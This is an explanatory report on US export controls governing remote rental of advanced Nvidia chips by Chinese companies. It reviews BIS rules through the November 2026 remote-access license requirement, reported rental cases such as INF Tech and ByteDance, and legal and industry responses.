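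Much of the industry asked BIS to hold off on cloud export controls, and many commenters warned against restricting remote access, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). CSET also opposed controls on US providers that rent to Chinese companies, partly because it thought few Chinese companies were seeking restricted chips that way. It expected this to remain true while the gap between the computing power available in China and elsewhere was still fairly small. CSET was right to include that condition, because the gap grew when Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell chips.

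### Conditions on the companies that buy the chips

BIS next tried to influence renting through the data centers that needed its permission to receive chips. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) set out the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) program. Once BIS and other agencies approved a data center, suppliers could ship chips to it without a separate license for each order.

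An applicant had to submit a plan describing how much computing power its different uses required and, unless the law prevented it, a list of its current and potential customers. Its national government had to give the United States assurances about security. After approval, the data center had to admit US inspectors and report twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them, and who its customers were. BIS said it might impose further conditions, such as a promise not to provide "computing power above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern", but it did not define those thresholds in the rule.

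This was a thorough check on who was renting, and it included the right to inspect. But the program was voluntary and open only to data centers in places where chips needed a license. A Saudi data center had a reason to apply, while an Indonesian one could already buy the same chips without a license and had nothing to gain from showing BIS its customer list.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have changed that. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in January 2025, required a license to send advanced chips to any buyer in any country, with exceptions for buyers and places that BIS considered low-risk. Officials would judge an application by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted. They wanted the largest clusters to go to countries with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. One reason BIS gave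 was that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without controls.

The rule would have affected renting indirectly, because a data center that needed a license for its chips would have had to satisfy BIS about how it would use them. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, though some security requirements had a later deadline. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so Indonesian and Malaysian buyers could again order chips without a license.

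On the same day, BIS issued guidance on chips used for AI training. BIS warned that a supplier could need a license if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country. A US person who knowingly supported such training could also need a license. The guidance did not list renting chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work as an activity that could require one.

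The guidance also listed warning signs for companies that sell chips, such as a buyer that had not ordered advanced chips before October 2022 or could not show that its building had enough power and cooling to run them. These are good signs of smuggling, because a smuggler does not need a working data center. They are little help with rented chips, where the building, power supply and chips are all in order and the only concern is the tenant.

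A January 2026 rule meant to loosen the controls set the most detailed conditions on remote users. Under the rule, BIS would consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to buyers in China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming, as before, that it would refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,832, the same as the H100's. Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed the TPP limit.

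To benefit, an exporter must submit the Chinese recipient's procedures for screening remote users, which must keep out military users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended IaaS customers who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Any provider that rents out the chips must agree not to share the parameters of models trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS consents. It must also keep barred parties from using those models remotely.

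A US exporter has few ways to verify what a data center operator in Shenzhen says about its customers. BIS promised to confirm the certifications routinely, but it is doubtful how well it could do that inside China. The conditions have also had little chance to work because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the Chinese government blocked imports of the H200 to protect its own chip industry.

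By early 2026, the rules treated the same Chinese company very differently depending on how it obtained its chips. The table assumes that the company has no military connection and is not on the Entity List.

| What the company does | US license | Checks on remote users |
|---|---|---|
| Buys H200s for a data center in China | Required; BIS decides case by case | Required, with a list of certain users |
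| Buys H200s for its own data center in Malaysia | Required; BIS presumes it will refuse | None specified, since approval is unlikely |
| Rents Blackwell chips from a Malaysian-owned data center | Normally none | None |

The last option gave the company the most powerful chips with the fewest conditions, but it had to trust a foreign provider with its work.

### Who rented what

Most public information about these rentals comes from journalists citing unnamed sources. The table lists the best-known cases and the kind of evidence for each.

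| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS, through a Chinese reseller | A100 and H100 servers, for about $28,000 | March 2024 | Chinese tender document |
| ByteDance | Oracle, United States | Nvidia chips, number unknown | Reported in 2024 | Unnamed sources |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 GPUs in 32 GB200 racks | October 2025 | Newspaper investigation; companies' replies |
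| Tencent | A data center near Osaka | Blackwell chips | Reported in December 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | Blackwell chips; project valued at $2.5 billion | Reported in 2026 | Newspaper report |
| Customers of Megaspeed | Megaspeed, a Singapore company | $2 billion of Nvidia chips | Bought from 2023 | Newspaper investigation; US inquiry |
| Moonshot AI | Unnamed data center, Thailand | GB300 servers | Alleged in July 2026 | Statement by a White House official; China denies it |

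#### Tenders for AWS and Azure

The tenders are the firmest evidence because the customers published them. Reuters examined more than 50 Chinese procurement documents in August 2024 and found at least 11 institutions seeking restricted US technology or AI services through the cloud. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan for an AWS account with access to A100s and H100s. At $5 per GPU-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, that would rent eight GPUs for about a month. Sichuan University wanted only to use OpenAI's finished models through Microsoft's Azure.

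Amazon told Reuters that AWS complied with all applicable US laws, and nothing in the tenders contradicts this. AWS sets quotas and can check accounts, but the university used AWS through a reseller. Even a complete check would have found only a customer that AWS was allowed to serve.

#### ByteDance

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has been linked to much larger rentals. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. Contracts of this kind go through Oracle's sales staff, who would have known who ByteDance was. ByteDance was a large customer with good credit, and Oracle had no legal reason to turn it away.

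Oracle also has a large site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that the site cost $2.7 billion and holds B200s and B300s with the computing power of 84,000 H100s. Epoch AI uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate how many chips a building can hold. Satellite images don't show which customers use the chips, so the estimate is not evidence that ByteDance is a tenant.

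ByteDance reportedly has access to a cluster of Blackwell chips in Malaysia. AInauten, an AI newsletter, identifies the provider as Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that buys directly from Nvidia and operates only in Malaysia. The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that ByteDance had also been discussing using more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. If ByteDance had tried to buy the chips in Malaysia itself, BIS's headquarters test would have applied even there. Because Aolani was the buyer, the test did not apply to ByteDance.

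#### INF Tech

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, is the best-documented case. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Indosat installed them in Jakarta and rented them to INF Tech.

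According to the *Journal*'s sources, Aivres first found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat, and Indosat bought the racks only after it had signed the contract. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly also took part in the negotiations. Indosat therefore bought the racks to meet a Chinese company's demand, rather than renting out spare chips it already had.

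Nvidia said its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received shipments. INF Tech, Indosat and Fudan were not on the Entity List. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers have to meet the same requirements. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls.

If these accounts are accurate, each check worked as intended and none was designed to stop the deal. The size of the cluster made no difference. At 36,000 TPP per chip, the figure for a B200, the racks have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold that BIS adopted in November 2026. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would need a little under four months to perform as much computation as GPT-4's training used.

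The seller could have caught this case when it sold the chips. If the *Journal*'s sources are right, Aivres knew the tenant's name before Indosat ordered anything, and a license application could have required Aivres to tell BIS. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given officials a chance to ask who the racks were for, but BIS could still have approved the deal, so Tom's Hardware goes a little too far in writing that the rule would have prevented it.

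PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government put on its trade blacklist in 2023, owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, the US supplier. Inspur's listing did not by itself stop Aivres from buying Nvidia's chips and reselling them in Indonesia.

Other providers have found customers before buying chips. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. One of the fund's investors said its managers had urged him to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

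The same *Wall Street Journal* report described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home. A provider that watches its network for large transfers to China would miss data carried on hard drives. According to *Fortune* (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the reports.

#### Megaspeed

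Megaspeed is the case where the facts are most in dispute. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* summarizes a *New York Times* investigation into the company. Megaspeed split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese games company with state-backed investors, and quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through Inspur's US subsidiary. US officials have been investigating whether it helps Chinese companies get around export controls.

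If Megaspeed rents its chips to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, it is doing much the same as Indosat. If it ships chips into China, it is smuggling them, which has been illegal throughout this period. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* describes the US inquiry as a smuggling investigation. Nvidia has said it visited Megaspeed's sites and found the chips where they should be. The investigation has not led to a public finding against Megaspeed.

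If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, US rules required its suppliers to get a license for every sale after November 2023, and BIS would have presumed that it should refuse. Megaspeed's split from 7Road is therefore central to the case. A Singapore address proves little about who controls a company, so whoever sold Megaspeed $2 billion of chips had to establish whether its Chinese owners had really given up control.

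#### Moonshot AI

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on large numbers of answers from an American model, Anthropic's Fable. This technique is called distillation. According to *รู้จัก Moonshot AI*, an article on the Thai news site MGR Online, the White House also accused the company of training K3 on GB300 servers in Thailand. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations entirely baseless.

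The accusations about copying and about the servers in Thailand need separate evidence. MGR Online reports that Anthropic traced 3.4 million exchanges to fake accounts linked to senior Moonshot employees, which would support the claim about copying but wouldn't show where Moonshot trained the model. Some analysts also doubt that distillation alone could explain K3, since Fable had become public only shortly before. The public has only the US government's word about the servers in Thailand, though the government may have intelligence that it can't publish.

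It is also unclear which rule Moonshot or its cloud provider would have broken. The 2023 license requirement did not cover Thailand, and BIS guidance treated renting chips as a service, though BIS later claimed that some rentals had already been unlawful. Outsiders don't know the provider's name or the terms of the contract, so they can't tell whether it checked its customer.

Other reports make Moonshot's interest in foreign chips more plausible. According to Tom's Hardware, CNBC found that the company was talking to at least one European data center about clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs, mainly to serve its models, though it had also asked about training. The Standard, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot signed contracts in August 2026 to rent 32 B300 servers for 432 million yuan, which would be 256 GPUs at eight per server. The contracts valued each server at about 350 percent above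 the going US rate, so the controls may have raised Moonshot's costs even where they did not block access. The Standard does not say where the servers are. If they are in China, the contracts would be evidence that the chips were smuggled in rather than rented offshore.

Nvidia seems to have added its own limit on rentals. Tom's Hardware reports that the company told data centers not to rent more than 49 percent of their capacity to Chinese companies. To lease Moonshot 8,000 GPUs under that limit, a data center would need about 16,300 in total. The cap may keep sites from depending entirely on Chinese tenants, which would protect Nvidia if the US government changed the rules. It does not limit how much a Chinese company can rent across several sites. Congress had not closed this gap, because the Remote Access Security Act had passed only the House of Representatives.

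### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Nobody has published a reliable total for Chinese companies' rentals of foreign chips. The companies don't disclose them, and providers had no duty to report them to BIS. The available evidence suggests rapid growth. CNews' *Санкции США нипочем* (2025), a Russian report on a *Financial Times* investigation, says that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia. It also says that Chinese demand for foreign data centers had risen steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Tencent got access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a cloud deal in Japan, according to Benzinga's *Tencent Taps Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips Through Japan Cloud Deal* (2025).

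Some of this demand comes from serving customers rather than training models. CNews notes that Alibaba and ByteDance also use the leased data centers to sell cloud services to foreign customers, and ByteDance has AI apps with users around the world. When a Chinese company rents a cluster in Malaysia to answer questions from users in Brazil, it is still renting computing power abroad, but this matters less to someone worried about China's most advanced models.

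Converting the chips in the reported deals to H100 equivalents by TPP gives a rough measure of their computing power. One B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Where only a deal's dollar value is known, two other deals provide prices for estimating the number of H100 equivalents. Oracle's site in Batam provides the equivalent of 84,000 H100s for $2.7 billion, including the building. Indosat paid about $100 million for racks equivalent to about 5,200 H100s, but that price covers only the servers.

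| Deal | What is known | Equivalent in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 GB200 GPUs | About 5,200 | Reportedly installed |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | $2.5 billion project | 78,000 to 131,000 | Reported access |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200s | About 16,000 | Talks only |
| Moonshot, Europe | 8,000 or more GPUs | About 18,000, if they are B200s | Talks only |
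| Megaspeed | $2 billion of chips | About 62,000, at the Batam rate | Chinese customers' share unknown |

The deals in the table total between about 83,000 and about 230,000 H100s. The lower total counts only INF Tech and the lower figure for ByteDance in Malaysia, while the higher one uses the higher ByteDance figure and includes every other deal. A single cluster of 83,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 35 days. No one company could use these chips that way, because they are split among different customers in different countries.

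The true total could lie outside this range. ByteDance's project in Malaysia may not be complete, and its $2.5 billion value may include things other than chips. Megaspeed's purchases probably include older chips, for which the Batam rate is a poor guide, and some of the deals may overlap. The table also omits Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance's rentals from Oracle and any deals journalists have not discovered, which would raise the total. One unreported lease the size of Oracle's site in Batam would double the lower figure.

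## The US license requirement for data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies

The largest rentals of this kind now need a US license. BIS (2026) announced the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies even though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS said in the announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies don't usually credit others with their rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign that officials had disagreed about whether to issue this one.

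BIS attached the license requirement to the chips instead of the rental contract. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center rents, or will rent, more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies. A covered company is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. A data center that already has its chips needs a license before it starts renting more than that amount to covered companies.

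### What brings a data center under the rule

The requirement is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. The table lists its elements, based on two law-firm analyses, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Element | What section 744.24 covers |
|---|---|
| Items | Advanced AI chips, computers and other products that contain them, and related software and technology; not high-bandwidth memory sold separately |
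| Place | Data centers anywhere outside the United States |
| Users | Covered companies |
| Amount | Access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data center or across linked data centers |
| State of mind | "Knowledge", which includes being aware of a high probability |
| Events | Exports, reexports and in-country transfers, including a later change in how a data center uses its chips |
| Exceptions | Commercial recommender systems, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS; none of the EAR's general license exceptions |
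| Review of applications | Case by case |

BIS apparently adds up the computing power that all the covered companies at a data center rent, according to WilmerHale. Suppose two unrelated Chinese startups each rent 200 B200s from the same provider. Each has access to 7.2 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but their combined 14.4 million puts the data center over it. A single Chinese company could, however, rent 7.2 million TPP from each of several unconnected providers without putting any of them over the threshold.

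Once a data center gives covered companies more access than the threshold allows, the license requirement applies to chips going to that data center, even if its Chinese tenants won't use them. Read literally, the rule would require a supplier to get a license to send the data center even one more server, including one intended for a local hospital. A provider with Chinese tenants therefore puts its whole supply of new chips at risk.

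Linked data centers are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips between two cities and running them as one pool. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to covered companies from the rest. The definition seems to depend on how the operator runs its sites, so two sites are probably not linked if a customer rents them from unrelated providers and coordinates the training itself, by a method such as DiLoCo.

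BIS did not define "remote access", according to WilmerHale. Renting whole servers clearly counts. It is unclear whether BIS would also count a Chinese company paying for answers from a finished model, since the company uses the chips but never controls them.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. But that allowance limited what a buyer could import each year, while the new threshold limits what covered companies can use at any one time, regardless of when the chips arrived.

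### One sale, from the server maker to the tenant

Suppose a Japanese-owned data center near Osaka orders 64 servers, containing 512 B200s, from a server maker in California. A Singapore company whose parent company is in Beijing wants to rent all the servers. Their aggregate TPP is about 18.4 million.

The server maker has to find out who the tenants will be before it ships. BIS expects it to obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to provide it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether any customer is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country. This test is broader than the definition of a covered company. The checks would flag a tenant with a Chinese minority investor even if its ultimate parent was in Singapore, and the server maker would then have to work out who controlled it. BIS said it wanted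 to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed, which split off from a Chinese games company in 2023, illustrates this concern.

If the data center discloses the Beijing parent, the server maker must apply for a license, and BIS will consider the application on its merits. If the Beijing company tried to buy the same chips for itself, BIS would presume that it should refuse, so the treatment of rentals is more lenient on paper. It is too early to know whether BIS will approve many of them.

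The data center may decline to answer because its customer list is commercially valuable or because it has promised its tenants confidentiality. Under the new rule, BIS treats a refusal, or an inability to provide enough information, as a red flag and presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must resolve the red flag before it ships, for instance by getting the information another way. The license requirement depends on what the seller knows, so without this presumption the seller would be safest not asking. BIS's 2009 opinion had let cloud providers avoid asking about their customers, but the presumption makes it harder for providers that still do this to buy more chips.

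The presumption works less well against a data center that lies. The server maker has no contract with the tenant and can't inspect the tenant's accounts. If the data center supplies convincing documents for a shell company, the server maker may have no knowledge of the real owner and may ship without a license. The data center would then be the one breaking the rule, and BIS would have to uncover the violation in Japan.

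If the answers are satisfactory, the server maker can ship, but it must still warn the data center. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a seller without a license must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's authorization, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. The seller should also keep records of the checks. These steps prevent the data center from later claiming that nobody told it about the rule.

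A year later, the original tenant leaves and the Singapore company takes its place. The chips haven't moved, and the server maker may not know about the new tenant. BIS still treats the change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer, so the data center must get a license before it gives the Singapore company access. The same applies to a company that acquired the servers from someone else and had no part in the original sale.

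A large cloud company can have several of these roles at once. When AWS ships servers to its own data center in another country, it is the exporter, the operator and the company that rents out the chips. For those shipments, no outside supplier asks AWS about its tenants, so BIS has to rely more on AWS's own checks.

BIS also closed a possible loophole for servers made abroad. Under the EAR's de minimis provisions, a foreign-made product can fall outside US rules if US-controlled parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that a company can't rely on those provisions for a server containing covered chips if it knows the server is for a restricted use. BIS can also notify a particular company in writing that specified shipments need a license, which lets it act on intelligence about a buyer without changing the rule for everyone.

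### Work on behalf of someone else

A covered company doesn't have to sign the rental contract for the rule to apply. The threshold counts access "to or for" covered companies, including access through intermediaries. If the Singapore company rents through a Malaysian reseller, the data center is still providing computing power to a company with a parent in Beijing.

The rule can also apply when the tenant is an independent company. Suppose a Japanese AI developer with no Chinese owners rents the 512 B200s and trains a model under contract for a company in Shanghai, which never logs in to the servers. WilmerHale warns that suppliers need to look into such arrangements, because the requirements extend to a permitted customer that trains models for, or provides them to, an entity in a D:5 country.

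This part of the rule closes a gap but is hard to enforce. A search of company registers would show that the Japanese developer is independent. The data center could ask the developer whom it is working for and make it promise in the contract not to work for covered companies. But the bill and the network traffic would look the same whether the developer was training the model for itself or for the Shanghai company. The developer might also do both, and the data center couldn't see how it had divided the chips.

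WilmerHale's phrase about providing models is also difficult to apply because many AI companies sell access to their models worldwide, and some of their customers may have parent companies in China. If BIS counted the chips used to answer those customers' questions, a cloud provider serving such an AI company would have to estimate how much of the AI company's traffic came from covered companies. BIS may not intend to count those chips.

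### The exception for recommendation systems

The license requirement doesn't apply if the access is only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app or suggests products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. To use the exception, the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

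The exception could benefit ByteDance, which reportedly rents large clusters abroad and depends on recommendations for TikTok, as well as Chinese online retailers with customers in other countries. BIS doesn't seem to consider better video recommendations much of a threat to national security, and the exception lets these companies keep ordinary business on rented chips.

Because of the word "exclusively", a cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a language model at night doesn't qualify for the exception. However, a provider would struggle to confirm what the tenant is doing. The power readings that researchers have tested can often distinguish training from inference, but companies train recommender systems too, so a provider would have to tell one kind of training from another or rely on the tenant's word. Part of the rule therefore depends on how tenants use their chips,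 which providers know much less about than how many chips they rent.

### Rentals that began before the rule

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions" (section 744.24(b)(3)). They must have the license by that date, so they depend on how quickly BIS processes applications.

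If INF Tech is still renting all 2,304 of its GPUs in Jakarta, Indosat is well over the threshold. Indosat could apply for a license, end the lease, or, if it had no other covered tenants, reduce the rental to about 333 GPUs. The reduction would leave INF Tech with enough chips to serve a large model but far fewer for training a new one.

WilmerHale points out two gaps in the provision. BIS didn't specifically define "significant", although the term seems to refer to the 12 million threshold. It also didn't say which prohibition the license would lift. A license normally permits something that is otherwise illegal, such as an export. A data center that keeps its existing tenant isn't importing chips or changing their use, so it is unclear which act would be illegal without a license.

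The threat may work even if that question has no good answer. A cloud company that wants to stay in business needs newer chips every few years, and BIS can make its suppliers apply for a license each time. A provider with no plans to buy more chips has less to lose, and might run the ones it has for its Chinese tenant until they wear out.

### Five countries and the advantage for US companies

The same rule created a separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to prohibited users. It covers shipments to these countries and transfers within them, regardless of who will rent the chips. Data center owners there, such as Indosat, now need BIS approval to get Nvidia's best chips.

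BIS reviews these applications case by case too. It considers US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. The governments of Malaysia and Singapore can therefore affect how easily their cloud companies get chips. BIS can add more countries to the list.

The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The supplier instead sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the type, quantity and TPP of the products. These reports should give BIS a fairly good record of the chips that US cloud companies install in the five countries, but not of who rents them.

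The US-headquartered recipient gets no such exemption from section 744.24. The table shows how the two requirements combine for data centers with different owners and locations, assuming no owner is a covered company and the recommender exception doesn't apply.

| Data center | License to receive advanced chips, with no covered tenants | License if covered tenants get more than 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
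| Japanese-owned, in Japan | No | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | No, but the supplier reports monthly | Yes |
| Any of these owners, in the United States | No | No |

A US cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license. BIS can defend the difference on security grounds, because it can investigate and penalize a US parent company more easily than a foreign one. The difference also gives US companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets, and local providers have good reason to resent it.

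According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires a license for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also restored its earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS abolished the Data Center VEU program, under which approved data centers would have reported their customers twice a year, but kept its general program for approved buyers.

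### Chips in Virginia

Section 744.24 doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Moving a chip from a US warehouse to a data center in Virginia is none of these. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* finds the same limit in the rule's instructions on customer checks, which refer to foreign data centers.

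ByteDance could therefore rent the same quantity of chips from Oracle in the United States, and Oracle would not need a license under section 744.24. A covered company that loses its cluster in Malaysia might move to a provider in the United States. US courts and investigators could then demand the provider's records or, with the right legal authority, stop the service. But Commerce never finished its 2024 proposal to make US providers verify their foreign customers, so the operator of a US data center may have weaker legal duties to investigate a Chinese tenant than an operator in Osaka that wants more chips.

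The gap exists because BIS chose to regulate renting through the movement and use of exported chips. To restrict rentals inside the United States, the government would need a rule about the service itself or the people who provide it.

### BIS's claim that some rentals were already illegal

BIS also maintains that some rentals have needed a license since 2023. Section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR already required a license for advanced chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Most companies thought this covered only chips that such an entity was buying. BIS now says the rule also covers chips for a data center where such an entity is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning the entity uses more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

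This test is based on a company's share of a data center, while the new threshold is based on the total TPP of the chips it rents. A Chinese startup that rents 60 of the 100 GPUs in a small data center is over 50 percent but far below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. A company that rents 10,000 of the 25,000 B200s in a building is below 50 percent, but its total TPP is 30 times the new threshold. The older test also depends heavily on what counts as the data center. INF Tech reportedly uses all of Indosat's 32 racks, but those racks might be only part of the equipment in the building.

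Companies that thought they were following the rules could face serious consequences. BIS says that violators should submit a voluntary self-disclosure, which usually leads to a smaller penalty. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties for export violations, so it can still pursue any deal made since November 2023. A company that applies for a license to continue an existing rental may also draw attention to how much of the data center its Chinese tenant was already using.

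Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past rentals contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the idea that the ban had always existed. BIS's own actions give good grounds for doubt. It didn't mention renting when it adopted the "for an entity" wording, and in the same 2023 rulemaking it asked the public whether it should add restrictions on IaaS. That would have been a strange question if it had just restricted the largest rentals. In May 2025, when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also said it wouldn't enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited IaaS for China.

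BIS does have an argument from the wording. If a data center orders chips only because a Chinese company has already agreed to rent them all, it is natural to say that the chips are for that company. INF Tech's lease fits this description if *The Wall Street Journal*'s account is right. The argument is weaker for a data center that bought chips for general use and later filled most of its space with Chinese tenants. In either case, US courts are reluctant to let an agency punish a company under an interpretation that the company couldn't reasonably have known about. BIS could more easily apply the test to deals made since November 2026, because it has now publicly explained how it reads the rule.

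### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS gets most of its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. BIS had long said that renting out computing power was a service and involved none of these. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule considerably narrows this position but doesn't entirely overturn it.

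BIS has the strongest case for requiring a license from the server maker in the Osaka example, because the server maker is exporting chips and BIS has often made licenses depend on what the recipient will do with a product. It is harder to justify requiring one from the data center when a new tenant arrives. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS can argue that renting to a Chinese company is a new end use. The data center can reply that it still owns and operates the chips, that it still uses them to provide cloud computing, and that only its customer has changed.

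The 90-day requirement for existing tenants has the weakest legal basis, since nothing about the chips changes. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule. It also notes that BIS had previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed one. This is only modest evidence against BIS, since an agency can support a bill just to remove doubt about its authority.

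The House of Representatives passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate version is S. 3519. The bill would add remote access to the activities that the government can control under the 2018 Act. It defines remote access as using a controlled item from a different location over a network connection, including the internet or a cloud service. This would avoid the argument over what counts as a transfer. It would also let BIS write rules for chips inside the United States, such as those in Virginia, because the definition doesn't require the chips to have left the country.

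The bill hadn't become law by 18 November 2026, and there is no sign that the Senate has passed it since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. If it became law, BIS would still have to write a rule before anyone needed a license for a rental in the United States.

A court may not settle the question soon. Congress exempted BIS's actions under the 2018 Act from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. A company might have to wait until BIS tried to penalize it and then argue that the rule was invalid. Few cloud companies would take that risk with an agency whose permission they need for their next shipment. They are more likely to submit comments asking BIS to change the rule, as Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider.

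### What Nvidia, cloud companies and China have done

Before BIS announced the rule, Nvidia told data centers to keep their Chinese business below half. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company gave this instruction verbally and applied it to future contracts. Accounts differ on whether the limit applied to revenue, services or GPUs, perhaps because Nvidia didn't put it in writing. The limit closely resembles BIS's 50 percent test, so Nvidia may have known how BIS was reading the 2023 rule, or it may have picked half as a simple cutoff.

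Companies that sell Nvidia's chips have since gone much further than the law requires. They won't supply specialist GPU clouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report of 26 November cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The earlier restriction applied only to customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* (Leon).

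The sellers have practical reasons to refuse every provider with Chinese tenants. To apply the 12 million threshold, a seller has to know how many chips each covered tenant rents, whether the data center is linked to others, and whether any independent tenant is working for a Chinese company. The numbers may also change after delivery. A seller that refuses any provider with Chinese tenants only has to ask each provider whether it has any and keep the answer on file. It loses some sales, but when chips are scarce it can probably find another buyer.

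If sellers keep to this ban, it will affect customers whom the license requirement doesn't cover. A Chinese university that wants to rent eight GPUs for a month is far below the threshold, but a provider may turn it away to protect its chip supply. The published reports don't show how many sellers have adopted the ban or how strictly they check compliance. Some sellers may relax the ban once BIS has issued a few licenses and companies have a better idea of what the agency will accept.

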